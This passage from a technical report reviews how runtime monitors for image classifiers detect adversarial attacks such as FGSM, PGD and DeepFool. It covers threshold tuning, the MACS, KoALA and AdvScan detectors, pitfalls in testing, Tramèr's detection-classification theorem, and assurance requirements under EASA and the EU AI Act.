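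Fitting the detector on examples of the exact attack, rather than on three other attacks, added 2 to 11 percentage points on VGG16 and at most 3 on the transformer. These gains may understate the value of knowing the attack, because the other attacks were closely related to it. For example, the weights for PGD came partly from BIM images, and BIM takes the same signed steps as PGD. The detector was fitted on attacks in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work without any attack examples.

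The weights transferred much less reliably between sets of new classes. When Capelli and colleagues fitted the detector on photographs of places, it separated such photographs from CIFAR-100 images on the transformer with an AUROC of 99%. When they fitted it on SVHN house numbers instead, the AUROC for the same task was 3%, which means it almost always ranked the two kinds of image in the wrong order. On VGG16, the AUROC was 99% with either fitting set.

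In another test, the detector's weights were fitted without any abnormal images, to separate correct from wrong predictions on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions on ordinary images, the detector accepted 85% of successful PGD images and 84% of successful DeepFool images on VGG16. On the transformer, it accepted 92% and 93%, respectively.

Fitting a detector on examples of an attack does not guarantee that it will detect that attack well. On the transformer, the one-layer version had an AUROC of 74% against C&W, while the version fitted on C&W images had 60%.

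### Four ways to tune a threshold

Most monitors in this report don't need attacked images to compute a score, but someone still has to choose a threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues) examines how much that choice depends on knowing the threat. The study scored each monitor on how well it detected the classifier's wrong predictions (OMS).

They built 24 monitors by combining four scores (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) with the three datasets and two types of network from Guérin and colleagues' perfect-detector simulation. They tested each monitor against the same nine kinds of threat as in that simulation, one at a time: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts, and FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

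The threat under test is the target threat. The researchers split both the clean test images and the target threat's images in half. They kept one half of each to evaluate the monitor, and chose the threshold on one of four tuning sets made from the remaining data:

- clean images only
- clean images and the target threat
- clean images and the other eight threats
- clean images, the target threat and the other eight threats.

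The classifiers got between 7% and 27% of the clean test images wrong, so even a clean tuning set contains errors the monitor should catch. An engineer who uses only clean data is tuning the monitor on these ordinary errors and hoping the same threshold will work for attacks.

Adding the target threat matches common research practice. Researchers in several studies have split the evaluation data into validation and test halves, then tuned their monitors on the validation half, which contains examples of the threat being tested. Dang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a safety system meant to catch unforeseen threats. Engineers who had examples of a threat would normally add them to the classifier's training data.

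### Why F1 led to rejecting everything

The researchers tuned each threshold by trying every possible value and keeping the one with the best result on the tuning set, measured at first by F1. The 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets gave 864 cases, and in 116 of them the chosen threshold rejected every image in the evaluation set.

They blamed the unequal numbers of wrong and correct predictions in the tuning sets. The sets with eight other threats contain many errors, because every prediction on a new class is wrong and strong attacks succeed on most images. If nearly all predictions in the tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects every prediction has perfect recall and high precision.

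They therefore also tried the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. If a monitor rejects everything, its specificity is zero, and so is its g-mean.

The table compares the two measures on two invented tuning sets of 1,000 predictions. The "selective" monitor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the correct predictions.

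| Measure | Monitor | 70 errors, 930 correct | 850 errors, 150 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Selective | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| F1 | Rejects everything | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| g-mean | Selective | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| g-mean | Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |

The selective monitor has the higher F1 on the first set, but the useless one has the higher F1 on the second. The g-mean doesn't depend on how common errors are, because recall is computed only on wrong predictions and specificity only on correct ones.

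F1 also works better if the tuning set is more balanced. The researchers repeated correct predictions or errors, whichever were rarer, until the ratio of errors to correct predictions was between 0.4 and 0.6. At a ratio of 0.5, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.50, and the selective monitor has 0.73. They used this balanced F1 and the g-mean in the rest of the study. Balanced F1 generally led to stricter thresholds with higher recall, while the g-mean led to thresholds that accepted more correct predictions.

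### What knowing the threat added

For each criterion, the researchers ranked the four tuning sets on each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, then tested whether the average ranks differed.

Of the sets used to choose the threshold, the one containing clean images and the target threat ranked best under both criteria. Adding the other eight threats to that set worsened the results. With those eight included, removing the target threat made no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to the target threat's images being too small a share of the set to influence the threshold.

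Without examples of the target threat, developers can tune a monitor on clean images alone or on clean images plus unrelated threats. Adding unrelated threats helped when the tuning criterion was balanced F1 and hurt when it was the g-mean. The researchers then compared the better option under each criterion. Tuning on clean images alone with the g-mean led to higher g-means on the evaluation set than tuning on both with balanced F1 (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and F1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). They recommend the first option for systems whose threats are unknown.

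The usual rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. On clean tuning data, this rule led to lower recall, F1 and g-mean than optimising the g-mean did, but higher precision and specificity, because it rejects fewer images.

These tests show that knowing the threat helps consistently, but ranks don't show by how much. The g-mean also weights recall and specificity equally, which may not suit a particular system.

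### How the threshold moves for FGSM

The Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with FGSM as the target threat, is an extreme case. It was chosen for close study because the monitor separated errors from correct predictions well, with an AUROC of 84.8%, and because the results varied most between tuning sets.

The published precision and recall imply that about a quarter of the predictions in the evaluation set were wrong. The last two columns show the results as counts per 1,000 predictions, 250 of them wrong.

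| Criterion | Tuning set | Recall | Specificity | Errors missed (of 250) | Correct predictions rejected (of 750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced F1 | Clean only | 0.971 | 0.549 | 7 | 338 |
| Balanced F1 | Clean and FGSM | 0.909 | 0.681 | 23 | 239 |
| Balanced F1 | Clean and other threats | 0.937 | 0.649 | 16 | 263 |
| g-mean | Clean only | 0.909 | 0.681 | 23 | 239 |
| g-mean | Clean and FGSM | 0.879 | 0.713 | 30 | 215 |
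| g-mean | Clean and other threats | 0.613 | 0.843 | 97 | 118 |

The monitor's scores and AUROC are the same in every row. Only the threshold differs, yet the number of missed errors ranges from 7 to 97.

A threshold set using only clean images is stricter than it needs to be for FGSM. The classifier's ordinary errors score close to its correct predictions, so the monitor has to reject many correct predictions to catch them. FGSM errors have more unusual scores, so a more lenient threshold would catch most of them.

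The other threats spread the scores out in both directions. Some almost invisible changes cause errors with normal scores, while the classifier still gets some visibly altered images right. Choosing the threshold by balanced F1, which favours recall, makes it stricter to catch the errors with normal scores. Choosing it by g-mean, which gives more weight to specificity than balanced F1 does, makes it more lenient to accept the altered images that the classifier gets right. This lenient threshold then misses 39% of the errors under FGSM.

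In this example, knowing the attack hardly matters if the engineer uses the g-mean. Tuning on clean images alone gives a g-mean of 0.787, compared with 0.791 when the tuning set includes FGSM images. Dang and colleagues suggest that clean data works well here because FGSM images look so much like the originals.

As a compromise, they also suggest adding only threats of the same kind as the expected one, such as other adversarial attacks, but they did not test this. Capelli's results for layer weights give some reason to think it could work, since weights fitted on three attacks mostly transferred to the fourth.

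### Recent detectors that need no attacked images

Three recent detectors for adversarial inputs are not fitted on attacks. Capelli and colleagues developed one of them, Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS). *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) compares two ways of classifying the same image. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures the power that a chip uses while it runs the classifier. The results in the table are not comparable because each paper measured something different.

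| Detector | Needs beforehand | Attacks in the detection tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | Labelled training images and access to the inner layers | PGD, DeepFool, BIM, C&W | AUROC of 78–93% on VGG16 and 85–95% on ViT-B/16 |
| KoALA+ (the improved version) | Clean images for retraining the network, and a new final stage | FGSM, PGD, C&W | Flags 69–74% of attacked images |
| AdvScan | About 100 clean power measurements per class, for each model and device | FGSM, PGD, C&W | 40 wrong decisions on 318,400 inputs |

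#### MACS

MACS checks whether the layers of a network are consistent with its final prediction. For each chosen layer, it compresses the layer's input, sorts the compressed training images into clusters, and counts how often each class occurs in each cluster. It uses these counts to estimate from each layer which class a new image belongs to. The estimates from all the chosen layers form a map, and the score is the similarity between this map and the average map of the predicted class. The average uses only training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. If the estimates from the early layers favor "cat" and the network predicts "truck", the score should be low.

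Capelli and colleagues compared MACS with MSP and with feature squeezing, which filters the image in several ways and checks whether the network's output changes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions on ordinary images.

| Detector | PGD, VGG16 | PGD, ViT | DeepFool, VGG16 | DeepFool, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
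| MACS | 73% | 53% | 36% | 23% |
| MSP | 85% | 71% | 19% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | 32% | 48% | 67% | 43% |

MACS did better than MSP against PGD but still accepted most of the PGD images. Its AUROCs for that attack, 79% and 87%, suggest much better detection than this. Both MACS and the far simpler MSP did well against DeepFool.

Feature squeezing caught the most PGD images, but its filters took 290 times as long to run as VGG16, while MACS took about three times as long as VGG16. Capelli and colleagues note that feature squeezing works best when engineers choose filters to suit the attack, so it too can depend on knowing the attack in advance.

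DeepFool usually succeeds on nearly every image, but it fooled VGG16 on only 82% of correctly classified images and the transformer on only 53%. The detection figures cover only the successful attacks, so they may not apply to a version of DeepFool that also succeeds on the harder images.

#### KoALA

KoALA replaces the network's last layer. It compares an image's features with the average features of each class, using two measures of distance. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is sensitive to small changes spread over many features. The other measure, related to the L0 norm, counts the features that differ from the class average by more than a set fraction of the mean difference, so it is sensitive to large changes in a few features. KoALA finds the nearest class under each measure and flags the image as an attack if the two classes differ.

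The idea is that an attacker with a limited budget can make a few large changes or many small ones, but will struggle to fool both measures with the same change. The two measures also have to agree on clean images, so Li and Shoukry retrain the network on those. KoALA+ adds a few features that separate the classes further.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 2/255, KoALA+ flagged 71.3% of PGD images, 73.5% of FGSM images and 68.8% of C&W images. These rates are much more even across attacks than those of the logit-based monitors. But KoALA+ got only 87.0% of ordinary images right, compared with 95.2% for the original network. Part of that gap may come from images that it flagged by mistake.

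Li and Shoukry also report a recall of 0.97 against PGD. This is higher than the detection rate of 71% because it counts an attacked image as caught if KoALA+ either flags it or accepts it with the correct class. The other 3% of attacked images led to an accepted wrong prediction. This recall is a useful measure of safety, but it is not the share of errors that a monitor catches, since a strong classifier could have a high recall without flagging anything.

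The abstract gives a recall of 0.94 for CLIP, a larger network, on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. The detailed results give 0.88 for KoALA+ and 0.94 for a variant that uses three distance measures. False alarms were common on this dataset, where the basic two-measure version flagged or misclassified 2,206 of 5,000 ordinary images.

The paper includes a proof that KoALA must detect an attack if the average features of the true class and the wrong class are far enough apart and the attack changes the features only by a limited amount. In the test with PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 3,345 of 5,000 images met the condition, and none of them led to an accepted error, compared with 965 of the other 1,655. The condition depends on the true class, so a deployed system cannot check whether the guarantee applies to a given image.

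#### AdvScan

AdvScan is meant for small chips that run a classifier whose owner keeps its weights secret. The user puts a resistor in the power supply and records the voltage while the chip computes the last layer. AdvScan filters out most of the noise and correlates the recording with a stored one from an ordinary image of the predicted class. It flags the image if this correlation differs too much from those for other ordinary images of that class.

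Paul and Zuzak set the limit at a p-value of 10⁻⁵. With about 100 stored recordings per class, AdvScan flags an image only if the correlation is at least roughly 4.7 standard deviations from the mean. They tested two microcontrollers with classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and spoken commands. They ran FGSM and PGD with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, or about 3/255 to 25/255 on image data. AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The check took about 2.6 milliseconds on the chip, including just under 1 millisecond for the classifier.

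AdvScan's figures are far better than those of any other detector in this report, but they come from one laboratory, with two chips and small networks. Other researchers would need to reproduce them before an engineer could rely on them. AdvScan also needs new recordings whenever the model or the chip changes, and possibly as the chip ages.

The monitor's stored recordings contain no attacks, but attacks influenced its design. Paul and Zuzak chose to monitor the last layer because a PGD image stood out most clearly there in a preliminary test.

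One test of AdvScan used an attacker who knew the detection threshold and weakened the attack until AdvScan accepted the image. In 500 runs, none of the accepted images still fooled the classifier. The attacker changed only the strength of the attack, and did not search for changes that would both fool the classifier and keep the power recording normal.

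## What a test with these attacks shows about a deployed monitor

If a monitor accepts most of the normal-looking images that PGD causes a classifier to get wrong, the test proves that the monitor has a weakness, although it may still be useful against fog or new classes. Passing the test proves less, because the result applies to one attack with particular settings, on one classifier, at one threshold. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool target only the classifier, so the results set no bound on what an attacker who also accounts for the monitor could achieve.

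### Attack settings and library defaults

A larger budget is always at least as hard a test for a classifier, because it allows every change that a smaller one does, but it can be a harder or easier test for a monitor. It lets PGD produce more confident errors, which helps the attack get past MSP, but it may also push the images' features further from those of the training images, which makes them easier for a Mahalanobis monitor to catch. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis detectors flagged far more PGD images at 8/255 than at 1/255. More steps can also make the attack harder or easier to catch. No single setting is the worst case for every monitor, so a tester has to try several.

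Many papers use a software library's default settings. Guérin and colleagues, for example, used the defaults in Torchattacks. Those defaults have changed. The older values below come from code on Snyk's *How to use torchattacks* page, and the newer ones from the current Torchattacks documentation.

| Attack | Older default | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.007 (about 2/255) | ε = 8/255 |
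| PGD | ε = 0.3 (about 77/255), 40 steps of 2/255 | ε = 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255, random start |
| DeepFool | – | At most 50 steps, overshoot of 0.02 |

The older values probably come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for FGSM on an ImageNet photograph, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for PGD on MNIST digits. Running both old defaults on the same photographs gives PGD a budget about 43 times as large as FGSM's, enough to change a pixel by 77 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

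The Snyk page gives no release number for the older code, so readers can't tell from it when the defaults changed. piwheels' *torchattacks* page lists ten releases between August 2021 and October 2022. If a paper says it used "default parameters", readers can therefore identify the attack only if the paper also gives the version.

Even the current documentation can mislead a hurried user, because its example code for PGD uses steps of 1/255 instead of the default 2/255. Ten such steps move a pixel value by at most 10/255, so a value that starts at one edge of the budget cannot reach the other edge, 16/255 away.

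### Failed attacks and small test sets

A detection rate for FGSM means little unless the tester removes the failed attacks or reports them separately. FGSM succeeded 59.21% of the time on the CIFAR-10 network of Lorenz and colleagues. At that rate, the network misclassifies 5,921 of 10,000 attacked images and classifies the other 4,079 correctly. A monitor that flags half of the images may have caught as many as 84% of the errors or as few as 16%, depending on which images it flagged. For PGD, which almost never failed, both figures would be about 50%.

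The problem also affects tools for engineers. Monitizer, a testing tool by Azeem and colleagues, fills its "Wrong Prediction" category of test images with FGSM images, though the classifier may label many of them correctly.

A small test set adds random error. Azeem and colleagues give the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around a measured rate p from n images:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

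If a monitor catches 90 of 100 errors, the interval is about 84% to 96%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval is 88% to 92%. The formula fails when a monitor misses nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width. After 100 errors without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Attacked versions of the same photograph are not, and neither are frames from the same video. In their landing study, Dario and colleagues kept all images of the same runway together when they divided their training data, because such images are too similar to separate. Their test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways, so an interval based on 2,212 would probably be too narrow.

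Testing a monitor on more images does not help if they are of an unrepresentative kind. In Azeem and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a monitor called GradNorm had the highest AUROC of any monitor on noisy digits, at 89%, but an AUROC of 0% on digits with inverted colours. A large test on only one of these kinds would have given a precise AUROC but a misleading picture of how well the monitor works in general.

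### When attacks are rare

Attacks may be far rarer in operation than in a test set, and the monitor's precision then falls accordingly.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of successful attacks and rejects 5% of ordinary images. For simplicity, assume that every attack succeeds and that the classifier makes no other errors. The table shows the results for one million images.

| Attacked images | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
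|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (1 in 2) | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in every row. With one attack per 1,000 images, the monitor would have to reject fewer than 0.08% of ordinary images for half of its rejections to be correct. That is about a sixtieth of its actual false-alarm rate.

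A real classifier also makes ordinary errors, and if the monitor catches some of them, its precision for wrong predictions will be higher than in the table. When attacks are rare, how often a rejection is warranted depends mostly on these ordinary errors, which an attack test does not measure.

### Cameras, printed objects and transferred attacks

The standard tests assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can set every pixel value exactly. An attacker outside the system usually has to work through a camera, with changing light, distance and angle. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some attacks still work when the images are printed and photographed, but the camera changes the image in ways the attacker did not choose, which could destroy a perturbation as small as DeepFool's.

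Attacks on physical objects often look quite different. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of monitors, describes adversarial patches, in which attackers concentrate visible noise in one area. Researchers have demonstrated patches against object detection, traffic-sign recognition and steering-angle prediction. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a test with a small L∞ budget does not cover it.

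In the studies so far, the closest test to a printed patch is Lorenz and colleagues' masked PGD, which alters only a square of the image. On CIFAR-10, an 8 × 8 pixel square, 6% of the image, fooled the classifier 68.06% of the time. On ImageNet, a 60 × 60 pixel square fooled the ResNet-50 98.48% of the time. But the attack changed the image file directly, so these figures do not show how well a printed patch would work or whether a monitor would catch it.

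An attacker without access to the classifier's weights can craft an attack on a substitute classifier and transfer it. Lorenz and colleagues did not test transferred or black-box attacks, which they left to future work. They expect black-box attacks to usually be easier to detect. If so, white-box tests would understate how well a monitor detects them.

### Why the tests are still useful

A good classifier makes few ordinary errors on which to test a monitor. Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gets about 468 of 10,000 ordinary test images wrong, while PGD can turn almost all of the 10,000 into errors. The attacked images keep their original labels because the change is too small to alter what they show. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and PGD needs ten at the current Torchattacks defaults. After retraining the classifier, engineers can run the same attack again to check whether the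 monitor has got worse.

The attacks also cause confident mistakes on images that look normal, which fog and new classes may not do. These mistakes exposed the weakness of monitors that rely on logits. That weakness matters even if nobody attacks the system, because a monitor that relies on low confidence to detect errors will miss confident ones, whatever their cause.

### Four levels of testing

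Lorenz and colleagues proposed a roadmap for testing OOD detectors on adversarial inputs:

1. Use strong attacks, and avoid settings that weaken them.
2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They suggest ImageNet-1K, whose images are closer to real scenes.
3. Plan how the detector will withstand countermeasures, since attackers have often broken new defences quickly.
4. Test the detector against attacks designed for it, and find out where it fails.

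They want every new OOD detector to be tested at the first level at least, even if its designers mainly care about something else. They included the fourth level for completeness from a security point of view, and do not consider it the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

Their study also included a vision transformer, Swin-T, tested on ImageNet, but the published detection results for it are identical to those for a ResNet-18 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. This is almost certainly a copying error, because FGSM fooled the two networks at very different rates, 75.09% and 95.46%. The study therefore provides no usable evidence on how well the detectors work with a transformer.

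As part of the first level, Lorenz and colleagues advise against FGSM because its single step is less effective than PGD. This is good advice for anyone who would otherwise use FGSM alone, but an attack that is weak against the classifier can still be hard for a monitor to detect. The Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet and the hardware monitor TERMon both did much better against PGD than against FGSM, so a tester who dropped FGSM would have overestimated both. It makes more sense to run FGSM alongside PGD and score only the attempts that succeed.

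### What a strong detection claim implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attacked image can be only somewhat easier than classifying it correctly, at least when ignoring limits on computation. This holds even though a monitor only has to flag the image as abnormal.

In this proof, a "detector" is a classifier and its monitor together. It either outputs a class or rejects the image. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects the image. The distance can be L2, L∞ or any other metric.

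Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image x′, which may be an attacked version of x:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, output its class.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must then find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted the image, so the class assigned to the image must be correct. Step 1 is safe for the same reason.

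For example, a detector that is robust at ε = 8/255 yields a classifier that withstands every change of up to 4/255. The argument resembles the result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier needs no extra training data, but it is impractical because step 2 searches a space with thousands of dimensions and has no efficient general method. Tramèr also shows the reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 gets a different class, so it also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust.

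Engineers can use the theorem to check whether a paper's claim of robust detection is plausible, by comparing the claimed accuracy at a given budget with that of the best robust classifier at half that budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, three of them from papers discussed earlier. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a cautious lower bound by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%.

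| Detector | Dataset | Claimed budget | Accuracy the claim implies at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr considers it far more likely that the tests were too weak than that the researchers had made a breakthrough without noticing, and later work broke many of these detectors. Most of the papers had shown that a detector caught some fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks of that size.

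The theorem applies only if someone claims the detection rate holds for every change within the budget. Catching 95% of PGD images does not by itself imply anything about robust classification. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the current RobustBench leaderboard gets 73.71% of images right under attack at 8/255. By the theorem, a claim of robust detection above that rate at 16/255 would imply a new record for classification.

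Tramèr concedes that a practical detector might exist where a practical classifier does not, because the implied classifier could be too slow to run. But he says nobody knows how to use extra computation at prediction time to make classifiers much more robust, and that the limiting factor seems to be training data. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee fit his view. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one such detector reached 37% at 8/255. Rejecting images thus seems to let a defence withstand perturbations about twice as large at similar guaranteed accuracy.

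The proof does not extend to adversarial patches, because their size is usually given as a number of adjacent pixels, and this measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

### What assurance work asks for

In aviation, assurance (showing with evidence that a system is safe enough to use) starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a component is meant to work. Dario and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the ODD in its 2024 guidance on machine learning and stresses the need to monitor for OOD inputs. The researchers tested how far monitors can meet this need on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

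The test combined three monitors. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach. The OOD monitor, described earlier, checks brightness and three other image properties. The OMS monitor checks whether the values in the network's last layer fall inside boxes, as Outside-the-Box does. A prediction counts as wrong if the network misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports one that is not there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

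| Monitor | All images rejected | Wrong predictions caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the OMS monitor was clearly selective. The ODD and OOD monitors rejected wrong predictions hardly more often than correct ones. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch far more errors than any one of them, but also conclude that they leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

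The OMS monitor is meant to catch adversarial attacks, but it was tested only on ordinary images and on five corruptions, such as fog and blur. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the OMS monitor caught only 6% of those errors, but the OOD monitor rejected every image. An adversarial perturbation is far smaller than this noise and would probably not change brightness or saturation enough to trigger the OOD monitor, so the system's protection against attacks remains untested.

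The study's three measures would also suit an attack test. They are the shares of all images on which the monitor catches a classifier error (safety gain), misses one (residual hazard) or rejects a correct prediction (availability cost). With these measures, a failed attack rightly counts as a correct prediction. The figures describe real operation only if the test contains a realistic share of attacks.

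Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify which attacks to test, what perturbation budget to use or what detection rate to reach, so a good result against PGD could support a provider's case for compliance but would not establish it.

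The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 applies to aircraft and cars only through the rules of their own sectors, so for a landing system, the evidence EASA accepts matters more than either date.
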